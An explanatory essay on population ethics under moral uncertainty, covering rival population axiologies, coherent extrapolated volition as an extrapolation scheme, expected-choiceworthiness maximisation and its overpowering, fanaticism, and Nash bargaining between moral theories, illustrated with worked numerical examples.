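# Bargaining and moral parliaments between rival views of population value

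## Three views of population value and the question they leave an extrapolation scheme

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live and who they will be. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) set much of its modern agenda. Philosophers still disagree about whether a larger population is better than a smaller one when the extra people would have good lives, and anyone with the power to shape the long-run future may have to act before that disagreement is settled. Some procedures for acting in that situation treat the rival moral theories as parties to a bargain, some give them delegates in an imaginary parliament, and some divide the available resources between them.

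The theories in dispute are population axiologies, which rank outcomes as better or worse when they differ in who exists and how many people exist. A hypothetical choice shows how much these theories disagree. Suppose 10 billion people are alive and must pick one of three futures. In Small, nobody else ever comes into existence and everyone has a lifetime welfare of 80, on a scale where lives above 0 are worth living. In Medium, another 90 billion people follow, and all 100 billion have a welfare of 30. In Large, a trillion people live in all, and everyone, including those alive today, has a welfare of 5.

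| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1,000 billion |
| Average welfare | 80 | 30 | 5 |
| Value on the total view (billions) | 800 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Value on a critical-level view, level 10 (billions) | 700 | 2,000 | −5,000 |
| Value on a person-affecting view (billions) | 800 | 300 | 50 |

Each view ranks a different population highest. Let X be a population of n people with average lifetime welfare w. On the total view, the value of X is nw, the sum of everyone's welfare. The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount c from each person's welfare before summing, so the value is n(w − c). The two views are the same when c is 0. When c is 10, each of the trillion lives in Large counts as −5, so Large has a value of −5 trillion.

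On a person-affecting view, only some of the n people count. If k of them do, and their average welfare in X is v, then X is worth kv. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord describe two ways of picking out the k. Presentism counts the people who exist when the decision is made, while necessitarianism counts the people who exist in every option. Here both rules pick the same 10 billion, so both put Small first. They differ over people who do not exist yet but will exist whatever anyone decides, whom only necessitarianism counts. Both are attempts to capture Jan Narveson's slogan, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Both also have structural oddities that cause trouble in a bargain. For example, a necessitarian ranking of two options can flip when a third becomes available.

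The total, critical-level and person-affecting views already disagree with one another, and there are other views. On the average view, only w matters. Variable-value views behave like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones.

### Why the disagreement lasts

The best-known objection to the total view follows from its formula. Because nw grows without limit as n grows, enough people can make up for any loss of quality. The 10 billion people in Small have a total welfare of 800 billion units, and more than 80 trillion people at a welfare of 0.01 each would have a higher total. This leads to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population, however happy, there is a better one in which nobody has a life more than barely worth living. Defenders of the total view tend to distrust the intuition that this is repugnant. The introductory article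 *Population Ethics* collects their reasons, including that people have a poor intuitive grasp of very large numbers and may picture a life barely worth living as bad, when by definition it is good.

A positive critical level blocks the conclusion as stated, because lives at 0.01 fall below c. But as Greaves points out in *Population axiology*, lives barely above the critical level bring back a milder version. With c at 10, anything over 70 trillion people at 10.01 outranks Small. Raising c makes this version easier to accept, since the lives in question are then fairly good, but it worsens another problem, the Sadistic Conclusion, which is that adding miserable lives can be better than adding a larger number of lives with positive welfare. With c still at 10, adding 10 billion people at a welfare of 5 subtracts 50 billion, while adding 1 billion miserable people at −20 subtracts only 30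 billion.

The Repugnant Conclusion is difficult to simply reject, because Parfit's mere-addition argument reaches it without assuming the total view. The argument starts with 10 billion people at welfare level 80 and adds another 10 billion at 60, leaving the first group unchanged. It is hard to say that this makes anything worse. Levelling everyone to 72 then raises both the total and the average and removes the inequality, so it looks like an improvement. The result is twice as many people, each a bit worse off than the original group, and repeating the two steps enough times leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living.

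The three views differ on which steps of this argument are acceptable. A believer in the total view accepts every step. A believer in the critical-level view accepts the steps until the added lives fall below c, after which each addition makes the outcome worse. A presentist does not object to adding people but rejects the levelling, because it takes 8 units of welfare from every person who already exists. All three replies are defensible, but each has drawbacks.

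Impossibility theorems by Gustaf Arrhenius, Erik Carlson and others generalize the point. Each starts from a list of conditions that look compelling individually (such as avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion, and never treating an equal distribution as bad in itself) and proves that no axiology can meet them all. The theorems do not establish which condition or background assumption to reject. Greaves notes that every such theorem so far includes the rejection of the Repugnant Conclusion, or of a close relative, so anyone who accepts those conclusions escapes all the theorems. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Others hold that some outcomes cannot be compared, or that the ranking of two options can depend on what else is available.

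### What an extrapolation scheme does when wishes conflict

An extrapolation scheme is a procedure for working out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, and then acting on the result. The best-known one is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the goal for a superintelligent machine. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew the facts.

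CEV applies the same idea to everyone alive, and to much harder questions than which box to choose. The machine would model people's minds and estimate what they would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would also account for how people influence one another as they grow. Then it would look for wishes that the extrapolated people share.

Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust such an estimate. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are today. Wishes cohere when they agree strongly, have little spread or muddle, and meet no strong opposition. He was explicit that this is not a majority vote, since a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear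 one held by 10 per cent. He also wanted it to take less consensus to rule out a narrow set of futures than to steer humanity into one.

Where wishes do not cohere, Yudkowsky says the scheme should hold back. If the course of humankind is not predictable, it should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the machine should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky allowed a limited search among plausible definitions of what humanity wants for one that gives a coherent answer, but the procedure must not manufacture agreement. The essay was a draft, and by the end he had downgraded his own rules about coherence and influence to optional extras, because he thought they might make the starting scheme too hard to replace with a better one.

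A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the core of the rule. The machine should ignore places where extrapolated wishes fail to cohere. If they fail to cohere everywhere, the designers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate and should think again. In the article's example, nearly everyone would want protection from a machine that turns people into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the machine should provide the protection and not interfere with the toppings. Yudkowsky similarly says, in a remark that heads the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, that where extrapolation has several possible end points, the machine should keep acceptable paths to them open and not make the choice itself.

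This works well for pizza, because each person can have their own topping. But there will be only one total population, so a future cannot be Small for those who favour Small and Large for everyone else. Holding back has an advantage at first, since a small population can grow later, while a large one cannot shrink by choice without somebody dying or going childless. But waiting forever amounts to choosing Small. And if objections count for more than proposals, the outcome may depend on which of the three futures the machine treats as the default that needs no approval, because each has convinced opponents.

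Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to give civilisation emergency aid rather than decide its future. That would leave the population question, still disputed, to whatever institutions came next.

The scheme extrapolates only people who are now alive. Who gets a say is a separate matter from whose welfare counts, so this limit does not quite amount to an endorsement of the person-affecting view. A living person can believe in the total view and use all her influence on behalf of people who do not exist yet. Still, the potential people in Large have no say of their own. Arbital defends the boundary as the simplest one that includes everybody in the present political process, and adds that living people can widen it if they would want to on reflection. A commenter beneath the article was unpersuaded, and imagined a parent of many children who demands weight for future generations.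 Later design proposals try to offer more than "wait" as a response to such conflicts.

### One unsure agent, or many people who disagree

The table of three futures fits two situations that are easy to confuse. In the first, a single agent does not know which view is right and has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) in each, such as 0.2 in the total view, 0.3 in the critical-level view and 0.5 in the person-affecting view. In the second, everyone is convinced of one view, but a fifth of the population holds the total view, three tenths the critical-level view and half the person-affecting view. A formula that takes weights and values as inputs gives the same output in both cases, and Greaves and Ord remark that groups whose members disagree could also use their approach to uncertainty.

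But the weights mean different things in the two cases. An unsure agent's credences should change with evidence and argument, and the agent would gladly replace all three with knowledge of which view is true. A share of the population is more like a claim, because its members can complain of unfair treatment, withhold cooperation, or misreport what they want in order to get more of it. An argument for a procedure in one case may therefore not apply in the other. For example, fairness between people is no reason to be fair to theories, since theories cannot be wronged. An extrapolation scheme plausibly faces both cases at once, because billions of people hold different views and many of them may still be unsure after extrapolation.

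The simplest rule for the unsure agent is "my favourite theory", under which she acts on whichever theory she has the highest credence in. With the credences above, she picks Small. Suppose she then notices that her 0.5 credence in the person-affecting view is really 0.25 in presentism and 0.25 in necessitarianism. Her favourite theory is now the critical-level view at 0.3, so she must switch to Medium, even though presentism and necessitarianism both still rank Small first. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) make this objection in *Moral Uncertainty* with the case of a woman who discovers that her utilitarianism was two slightly different theories. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, reply that two theories count as one if the agent is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. This does not help here, because presentism and necessitarianism differ on some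 choices. Counting theories this way also leaves most people with a tiny credence in any single theory, including their favourite.

Choosing the option most likely to be right would instead avoid the counting problem, but it ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who splits her credence equally between the hypothesis that chimpanzee welfare matters greatly and the hypothesis that it does not matter at all. Each of two options is permissible on one hypothesis and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the sensible choice, even though Susan is certain that it is not the best one. If that is correct, a good procedure must sometimes select a compromise that no theory ranks first.

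Their own default is maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory. The agent scores each option by multiplying its value on each theory by her credence in that theory and adding the products, then picks the option with the highest total. Greaves and Ord call this total expected moral value. The main argument for MEC is that we should treat moral doubt like any other doubt. Nobody thinks that uncertainty about the thousandth digit of π calls for a special theory of betting, even though the digit is a necessary truth, and moral truths are presumably necessary too. For the three futures, the totals are 770 billion for Small, 1,350 billion for Medium and −475 billion for Large, so the agent picks Medium even though half of her credence is against it.

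That sum depends on the assumption that one unit on the total view's scale is worth one unit on each of the others. This is an intertheoretic comparison, and it is not obvious that the theories themselves provide one. Greaves and Ord give the example of an agent split evenly between the total and the average view, who compares four people at a welfare of 50 with sixteen people at 25. If she uses the two views' numbers as they stand, the larger group comes out better. If she multiplies the average view's numbers by a million, which never changes which option is better on that view, the smaller group does. Some philosophers conclude that such comparisons are meaningless, and if they are right, MEC cannot be applied.

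Those who think the theories can be compared have proposed different methods. One is based on the theories' content. The total view and presentism seem to agree on what a unit of welfare is worth to a person alive today and to disagree only about who else counts, so it is natural to give that unit the same value in both. Medium's win rests on this assumption. Another method uses only the theories' structure, for instance by stretching each theory's scale so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same size. On that rule, with the same credences, Small scores 0.74, Medium 0.57 and Large 0.20. The recommended population drops from 100 billion to 10 billion, although the agent has not changed her mind about anything in ethics.

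A third proposal holds that theories already come with values on a universal scale. "The total view" is then a family of theories that share the same rankings but differ in how much is at stake, and the agent spreads her credence over the family. This answers the objection that comparisons of value between theories are meaningless, but it doesn't determine which comparison is right in any given case. If she does match theories by content, the total and critical-level values grow with the number of future people while the person-affecting values stay the same. This can lead to overpowering, where a theory with low credence decides the outcome because far more is at stake on it.

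## Why maximising expected choiceworthiness favours the total and critical-level views

Greaves and Ord show that overpowering happens systematically in population ethics. Suppose an agent follows MEC and has some credence in the total view, however little. In several important kinds of choice, she must then do what the total view recommends whenever the population is large enough, even if 99.9 per cent of her credence is in theories that recommend the opposite. If she has less credence in the total view, the population only needs to be larger.

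The argument covers five rivals to the total view: presentism, necessitarianism, the average view and two variable-value views. On the simpler variable-value view, n people with average welfare w are worth w × g(n), where g rises with n but levels off towards a ceiling. The argument requires each theory to rank all outcomes consistently and to measure how much better one is than another. This excludes some serious positions, such as Larry Temkin's, on which A can be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Critical-level views need separate treatment because they can oppose the total view with stakes that grow as fast as its own when the population increases.

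### Three choices in which the numbers grow

The first choice is whether to add one person to a population of n people whose average welfare is a. The newcomer's welfare b is positive but below a, and nobody else gains or loses. On the total view, the addition is worth b, whatever n is. On the average view, it lowers the average by (a − b)/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The loss on a variable-value view shrinks in the same way. On either person-affecting view, the addition is worth nothing, because the newcomer does not exist yet and does not exist in both options.

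For any fixed exchange rate between the theories, the total view therefore determines the verdict once n is large enough. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.01 in the total view and 0.99 in the average view, and counts one unit on the average view's scale as worth a million on the total view's. If a is 80 and b is 5, she should still add the person once the population passes about 1.5 billion. Variable-value views rest on the opposite intuition, that below-average additions make a small population better and a large one worse.

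Greaves and Ord's result for this first choice depends on keeping the exchange rate fixed across worlds. An agent might reset it in each world so that an extra unit of welfare for one existing person has the same value on both views. In a population of n people, that unit raises the average by only 1/n, so she would multiply the average view's numbers by n. At every population size, the addition would then be about 75 worse on the average view and 5 better on the total view. It would have the higher expected choiceworthiness only if she had about fifteen times as much credence in the total view as in the average view. Greaves and Ord exclude such rates by assumption, which is reasonable.

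In the second choice, a risky policy would raise the total welfare of present people by s, but with probability r no later generations will exist. If N future people would otherwise live with an average welfare of d, the safe policy is better by rNd − s on the total view. In the third choice, present people can give up s to found k settlements on other planets, each with m people whose average welfare h is positive. Settlement is better by kmh − s on the total view, even if life there is mediocre.

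| Choice | What grows | Stake on the total view | Stakes on the rival views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one person | Existing population, n | b, fixed | Average: (a − b)/(n + 1); person-affecting: 0 |
| Risking extinction | Future population, N | rNd − s, no limit | Average: bounded; person-affecting: s |
| Settling space | Number of settlements, k | kmh − s, no limit | Average: bounded; person-affecting: s |

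The average view's stakes are bounded in the last two choices because an average always lies within the range of the welfare levels being averaged. A theory would avoid being overpowered in those choices only if its opposition to the total view grew without limit as the population grew. A reversed total view, on which happy lives are bad in proportion to their happiness, would meet this condition, but nobody holds that view.

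In the second and third choices, the gap in expected value between the options keeps growing as the population grows, so a large enough population can make up for a very small chance that the policy works. In all three choices, every increase in population helps the option that is best on the total view, so once that option ranks first, it stays first at any larger population.

### Several critical-level views act as one

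On every critical-level view, including the total view, whose critical level is zero, value grows in proportion to population. An agent with credence in several of these views does not need to work out which will outweigh the others, because together they act as a single view.

Suppose she has credences p₁, p₂ and so on in critical-level views with levels c₁, c₂ and so on, all on the same scale. For n people with average welfare w, these views contribute p₁n(w − c₁) + p₂n(w − c₂) + … to the expected value. This simplifies to Pn(w − c*), where P is the sum of the credences and c* is the credence-weighted average of the levels. A credence of P in a single view with level c* would contribute the same amount. In Greaves and Ord's example, credences of 40 per cent in the total view and 10 per cent in a view with level α contribute 0.4nw + 0.1n(w − α), which equals 0.5n(w − α/5).

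The agent who faced Small, Medium and Large had a credence of 0.2 in the total view and 0.3 in a critical level of 10. Her merged view therefore has a credence of 0.5 and a level of 6, although she does not believe that 6 is the right level. Large did so badly for her because its lives have a welfare of 5, so each counts as −1 on the merged view, and a larger population at that welfare would be worse. If everyone in Large had a welfare of 7 and there were 10 trillion of them, Large would score about 5,000 billion and beat Medium easily.

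The merged view therefore outweighs the other theories, and whether it favours adding people depends on whether their welfare would be above c*. Greaves and Ord think it probably would be in realistic cases of extinction and settlement. If future lives were mediocre, or if we had a lot of credence in a high critical level, the merged view would oppose a large population as strongly as the total view supports one.

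### How much is at stake in practice

A limit result doesn't show whether real populations are large enough for it to matter. To find out, Greaves and Ord compare the total view with a person-affecting view, assuming that a unit of welfare for a living person has the same value on both.

The extinction example assumes that humanity can expect another million years, with 7 billion new people every century, so 70 trillion people are still to come. The present generation can reduce the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime welfare. If future lives are as good as present ones, the reduction is worth 700 million lifetimes of welfare and the sacrifice amounts to 7 million. The sacrifice therefore produces a net gain of 693 million lifetimes on the total view and a loss of 7 million on the person-affecting view, so the total view has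 99 times as much at stake. Maximising expected choiceworthiness favours the sacrifice if the agent's credence in the total view is more than about 1 per cent of her credence in the person-affecting view.

The factor of 99 depends heavily on how long humanity is expected to last. If that were 20,000 years instead of a million, the stakes on the two views would be equal, and at 10,000 years the sacrifice would bring no net gain even on the total view. But a million years is probably not too generous, because even a small chance of surviving until the Sun dries out the Earth, more than a billion years from now, greatly raises the expected figure. The model also treats extinction only as the absence of later generations. If extinction killed people now alive, their deaths would also count on the person-affecting view, but reducing the risk by 1 in 100,000 would save 70,000 of them on average,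 which would offset at most 1 per cent of the sacrifice.

The settlement numbers are more extreme. Humanity settles 100,000 planets, about one in a million of those in the galaxy. Each settlement lasts 2,000 centuries, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. Measured in centuries of life on Earth, the gain is 100,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 10 million. The loss is a 10 per cent drop in quality of life for one century, or 0.1. The total view therefore has about 100 million times as much at stake, and a relative credence of 1 in 100 million is enough for it to determine the choice.

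Greaves and Ord add that the total view would still win for any remotely reasonable credences if there were only ten settlements, each lasting a thousand years. The same calculation then gives a ratio of 49, so the total view needs about 2 per cent as much credence as its rival. Most people who have thought about population ethics would probably give it that much, though 2 per cent is far more than 1 in 100 million.

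### What happens under other ways of comparing theories

Both ratios come from matching theories by content, and structural methods produce very different ratios. Range normalisation equalises the gap between the best and worst options across theories, so in a choice between settling and not settling, every theory that prefers one option has the same stake. This removes the ratio of 100 million, and the agent chooses the option preferred by the theories that together have more of her credence.

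Variance normalisation rescales each theory so that its values have a variance of 1 across the options. With only two options, it gives the same verdict. For Small, Medium and Large, with values measured from each theory's mean, the scores are 0.56, 0.15 and −0.71, so the agent again picks Small. These methods aim to give theories with equal credence equal influence, and a theory cannot gain influence just by having larger numbers.

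A drawback of range normalisation is that the recommendation depends on which options the agent includes. Suppose she adds a fourth future in which the 10 billion living people have a welfare of −1,000 and nobody else ever exists. Every theory ranks this future last, yet adding it changes her choice from Small to Medium. This is because it widens the person-affecting view's range so much that, after normalisation, the difference between Small and Medium on that view is very small.

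She could avoid this by normalising once over a very broad set of options, but it is hard to say what belongs in that set. Range normalisation also fails if the set includes ever larger populations, because the total view then has no best option. Variance normalisation can still work, but it allows some overpowering. If a theory ranks one of 10,000 equally weighted options far above the rest, which it ranks as equally good, that option lies about 100 standard deviations above the others. If another theory splits the same options into a good half and a bad half, the gap between the halves is only 2 standard deviations. The first theory can therefore decide choices between its top option and any other with about a fiftieth of the second theory's credence. This fits Greaves and Ord's finding that overpowering is considerably harder under structural methods but still possible under some of them.

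On the universal-scale approach, one version of the total view might make everything a million times more important than another does. Greaves and Ord recommend a very low credence in such "hysterical" versions. Subjectivists say that any of a wide range of exchange rates is rationally permissible. If so, two agents with the same credences in the three views may be right to act differently.

Hedging between methods of comparison tends to restore overpowering. Suppose the person-affecting stake in the settlement choice is 1 under both content matching and range normalisation, and the agent has only 10 per cent credence in content matching. The total view's average stake is still about 10 million. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) finds it somewhat plausible that the higher-stakes comparison should dominate in this way, but he worries that this becomes fanatical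 when credence in that comparison is very small. He also argues that people have been too quick to draw practical lessons from moral uncertainty, partly because many comparisons are reasonable.

### The average view in a large universe

Someone who dislikes these results might abandon the total view for the average view, on which future numbers seem to matter much less. Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that this may not help. Their argument concerns the background population, the lives that will be part of the world's history whatever anyone chooses.

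Suppose m people with average welfare x join a background of N people with average welfare z. The average changes by m(x − z)/(m + N). When N is much larger than m, the denominator is nearly constant, so the average view ranks additions by m(x − z), as does a critical-level view whose critical level is z. Variable-value views converge to the same ranking.

The background is probably very large. About 100 billion humans have lived so far, and if animals count, past mammals alone number perhaps 6.6 × 10¹⁷. Tarsney and Thomas reach that figure by assuming that 100 billion mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out, with an average lifespan of ten years. Even if they treat all these mammals as mice and weight them by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the total is equivalent to about 2 × 10¹³ humans, more than a thousand times the number alive today.

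To show how this affects the average view, they imagine a present generation of 10 billion people who can have an average welfare of 1.5, or of 1 if they sacrifice some welfare to make humanity's survival more likely. Without the sacrifice, the probability of survival is 0.5, and survival would bring 10¹⁷ future people with a welfare of 2. With no background population, the sacrifice is worthwhile on the average view only if it raises the chance of survival by 25 percentage points. With 10¹³ background lives at an average welfare of zero, an increase of 1 in 8,000 is enough. With 10²⁰, which might be realistic if there are many other civilisations in the universe, an increase of 1 in 40 million is enough, which is also the threshold on the corresponding critical-level view.

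A defender of the average view could reply that only the lives an agent might still affect should count. Tarsney and Thomas answer with a case in which two agents accept this restriction and have the same information, but act at different times. Together they bring about an outcome that both consider worse than another they could have brought about. The restriction would also leave a sizeable background population, since most choices will have little effect on how many wild animals live at each welfare level over the next century.

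Their argument does not establish that the average view favours a large future. If most background lives belong to flourishing alien civilisations, the critical level is high and adding ordinary human lives makes things worse. If most belong to small animals, the level is close to zero and may even be negative. The average view then no longer avoids the repugnant conclusion, because adding enough lives barely worth living would be better than adding any given number of excellent lives. Their theorems do not cover person-affecting views.

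### Whether the result refutes the method

MEC implies the Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion, which states that for any population, however large and happy, the agent should rank above it some population in which no life is more than barely above the merged critical level. The Effective Repugnant Conclusion is the same except that no life in the preferred population is more than barely worth living. MEC does not quite imply this second conclusion, because the merged level may be above zero.

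For the agent whose merged level is 6, about 150 trillion people at welfare level 6.01 outrank Small. If her credence were 0.01 in the total view and 0.99 in a person-affecting view, her merged level would be zero, and about 8 quadrillion people at welfare level 0.01 would outrank Small. Lowering her credence in the total view would only increase the number of people required.

Some will take this as proof that MEC is wrong. Greaves and Ord find this reaction reasonable and compare it to the usual response to Pascal's mugging, a case due to Nick Bostrom. An unarmed mugger promises to use secret powers to give you any finite amount of utility you name in return for your wallet. As long as you have some credence that he is telling the truth, a large enough reward would make handing over the wallet maximise expected utility. Most people conclude that something is wrong with expected utility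 when probabilities are minute and stakes are enormous. But they still insure their houses, even though the chance of a claim may be well under 1 per cent.

They place the Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion closer to the mugging, because it holds for arbitrarily small credences, and the choices about extinction and settlement closer to insurance. They say that, given the problems every population axiology faces, nobody should have less than about 1 per cent credence in the total view or its critical-level relatives. The advice in those choices is also not shocking, since most people already think extinction would be very bad. They conclude that MEC may need to be modified, but only for extreme cases.

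The insurance comparison fits the extinction case less well than it seems to. The agent has only 1 per cent credence in the total view, and the sacrifice has only a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing extinction, so the chance that the total view is true and the sacrifice prevents extinction is 1 in 10 million. Anyone who thinks that probabilities this small should count for less has a reason to resist the recommendation, although the same reason would apply to an agent who was certain of the total view and doubted only whether the sacrifice would work. The settlement choice does not have this problem if settlement is likely to succeed.

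This result is easier to accept when we consider the alternatives. Suppose an agent can secure a good outcome for certain. It seems reasonable to accept a 1 per cent reduction in the probability of success if the outcome becomes ten times as good, and to keep accepting the same trade. After a thousand trades, the probability is about 1 in 23,000 and the outcome is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as good. To avoid this, she must refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement overall. Neither is easy to defend, and the difficulty is not specific to ethics. If we should multiply probabilities by stakes under ordinary risk, a critic of MEC needs to explain why moral risk is different.

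### Fanaticism and the attempts to cure it

A decision theory is fanatical if tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs can dominate its recommendations. MacAskill and colleagues respond to the charge that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical by saying that whatever solves the problem for ordinary uncertainty will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker (2024) doubts this and examines the candidate solutions in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*.

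One response is to put a ceiling on value by having the agent run the theories' values through a bounded utility function of her own. Putting the ceiling inside each moral theory would fail, because on the total view every additional happy person adds as much value as the last. In his example, the agent has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory on which her two options are worth 10 and 5, and a credence of 0.00001 in a fanatical theory on which they are worth 5 and 1,000,000. Under MEC, she picks the second option, which has an expected value of about 15 against 10. With a utility function that levels off at 100, she picks the first, which has an expected utility of about 10 against 5.

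The same function gives poor results when a lot is at stake on both theories. Suppose one option is worth 100,000 on a theory with a credence of 0.49, the other is worth 10,000 on a theory with a credence of 0.51, and each is worth nothing on the rival theory. The function places both amounts so close to its ceiling that it treats them as equal, so the second option wins by 51 to 49 even though the first has ten times as much at stake. Baker adds that an agent who takes uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to use a bounded function at all. If the agent handles that doubt by weighing stakes, the unbounded method will tend to win, because far more is at stake on it. The agent could insist that people should follow the correct decision theory whether or not they know which it is, but would then need a reason not to say the same about moral theories.

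Another option is to ignore any theory one knows to be false. This may deal with the mugger, but nobody knows that the total view is false. It is also hard to know that a high-stakes version of a theory is false, since it gives the same recommendations and explanations as the ordinary version.

Infinite stakes are a worse problem for MEC. On the total view, a world with infinitely many happy people has infinite value. If an agent has some credence that an option is infinitely good and some that it is infinitely bad, the option's expected value is undefined, so MEC cannot rank it against the alternatives.

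Normalisation prevents fanaticism, but Baker objects that it also removes differences in stakes that should matter. He imagines someone who splits her credence evenly between Peter Singer's demanding view of what the rich owe the poor and Dudeism, a mock religion that advises people to take it easy. Normalising gives both views equal weight in deciding how she spends her time and money, though it seems that far more should go to the poor. Baker concludes that MEC is significantly less plausible than its competitors, and suggests that a theory with an entirely different structure might avoid fanaticism while remaining sensitive to stakes.

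His examples of fanaticism cast doubt on a method that gives nearly the same answer whether a person's credence in the total view is 20 per cent or 0.001 per cent. They do not settle the population case, because a person with 20 per cent credence is not acting on a remote possibility. Bargaining between theories has the different structure he asks for, since multiplying a theory's numbers by a million gives it no advantage in a Nash bargain.

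## Nash bargaining between moral theories

A bargaining problem arises when several parties could all gain from an agreement but want different agreements. The standard solution is still the one the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply it to a single agent who is unsure which moral theory is right, treating each theory she has some credence in as one of the parties. She calculates which option the solution selects and acts on it, so the bargaining is only a metaphor.

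Each theory i gives every option x a value uᵢ(x), and the agent has a credence pᵢ in the theory. She can choose lotteries as well as ordinary options, so if Small and Large are available, so is a coin toss between them. There is also a disagreement point, d, which gives each theory a starting level dᵢ. The gain from x on theory i is then uᵢ(x) − dᵢ. Among the options that are no worse than d on any theory, the agent picks the one that maximises the Nash product:

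(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂ × …

The model covers only theories that rank lotteries by expected value. This excludes theories with cyclic rankings, such as Temkin's, and theories that judge a lottery by its worst outcome. The model also requires the values of the options to be bounded. On the total view, that rules out menus that include infinite populations or have no upper limit on population size, so the Nash rule does not solve the problem that infinite stakes create for MEC.

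### Nash's axioms

Nash derived his solution from four conditions on a good-faith bargain. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) sets them out as follows.

- Scale invariance: measuring one party's values in different units, or from a different zero, does not change the outcome.
- Pareto optimality: no available option is better than the outcome for one party and at least as good for all the others.
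- Symmetry: parties with the same values and the same disagreement level do equally well.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that would not have won makes no difference.

The only rule that meets all four conditions maximises the product of the gains, with every party weighted equally. Greaves and Ord's unsure agent rarely has equal credences, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a weighted version, which gives up symmetry and raises each theory's gain to the power of the agent's credence in it. Economists have other arguments for the Nash solution, including models in which self-interested players take turns making offers and end up close to it.

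These arguments concern people, and not all of them apply to theories. Symmetry looks like a requirement of fairness, which does not apply between theories. Scale invariance carries over well, because if two theories have no common unit, a rule for choosing between them should not depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

### Why large numbers give a theory no extra power

Suppose someone multiplies all of theory 2's values by a positive number k and adds m. The disagreement level changes in the same way, so for every option:

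new gain = (k·u₂(x) + m) − (k·d₂ + m) = k × old gain

new product = k^p₂ × old product

The factor k^p₂ is the same for every option, so it doesn't change which option has the highest product. In the choice about settling space, the total view had 100 million times as much at stake as its rival. If the agent has a credence of 0.01 in the total view, multiplying that view's values by 100 million multiplies every option's Nash product by about 1.2 and leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas under MEC the factor of 100 million decided the choice.

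A similar calculation shows that dividing a theory into copies changes nothing. A theory with a credence of 0.5 and a gain of g contributes g^0.5 to the Nash product. If the agent splits it into two copies with a credence of 0.25 each, they contribute g^0.25 × g^0.25, which is also g^0.5. So, unlike someone who follows her favourite theory, an agent who uses the Nash rule has no reason to change her choice among the three futures when she divides her person-affecting view into presentism and necessitarianism, which assign the futures the same values. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which applies Nash bargaining to agents who are uncertain what kinds of agent they are cooperating with, uses the same property to justify weighting each type of agent by its probability.

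### Choosing a disagreement point

In a negotiation, the disagreement point is the outcome if talks fail. Because moral theories do not actually negotiate, there is no fact about what that outcome would be for them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore treat the disagreement point as something to choose, and judge each candidate by whether the bargaining rule produces sensible recommendations with it.

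One candidate is the anti-utopia point, which gives each theory its worst value among the available options. For the three futures, this means 800 billion on the total view (from Small), −5,000 billion on the critical-level view (from Large) and 50 billion on the person-affecting view (also from Large). No single option has all three values.

Another disagreement point is the random-dictator point, given by the expected values of a lottery that selects each theory's favourite option with probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory. With credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, she would get Large, Medium and Small with those probabilities. The expected values are 2,300 billion on the total view, −50 billion on the critical-level view and 500 billion on the person-affecting view.

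A third possible disagreement point is a fixed baseline, such as doing nothing. The baseline alone can determine the result. If doing nothing leads to Small, every other option is worse than the disagreement point on the person-affecting view, so the rule allows only Small.

The anti-utopia point can take the worst values from all the options or only from those on the Pareto frontier, where no alternative is better on one theory without being worse on another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt motivate the narrower version with the case of Abdullah, who has to award a grant and divides his credence between two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

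| Proposal | Value if all species count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that affects humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

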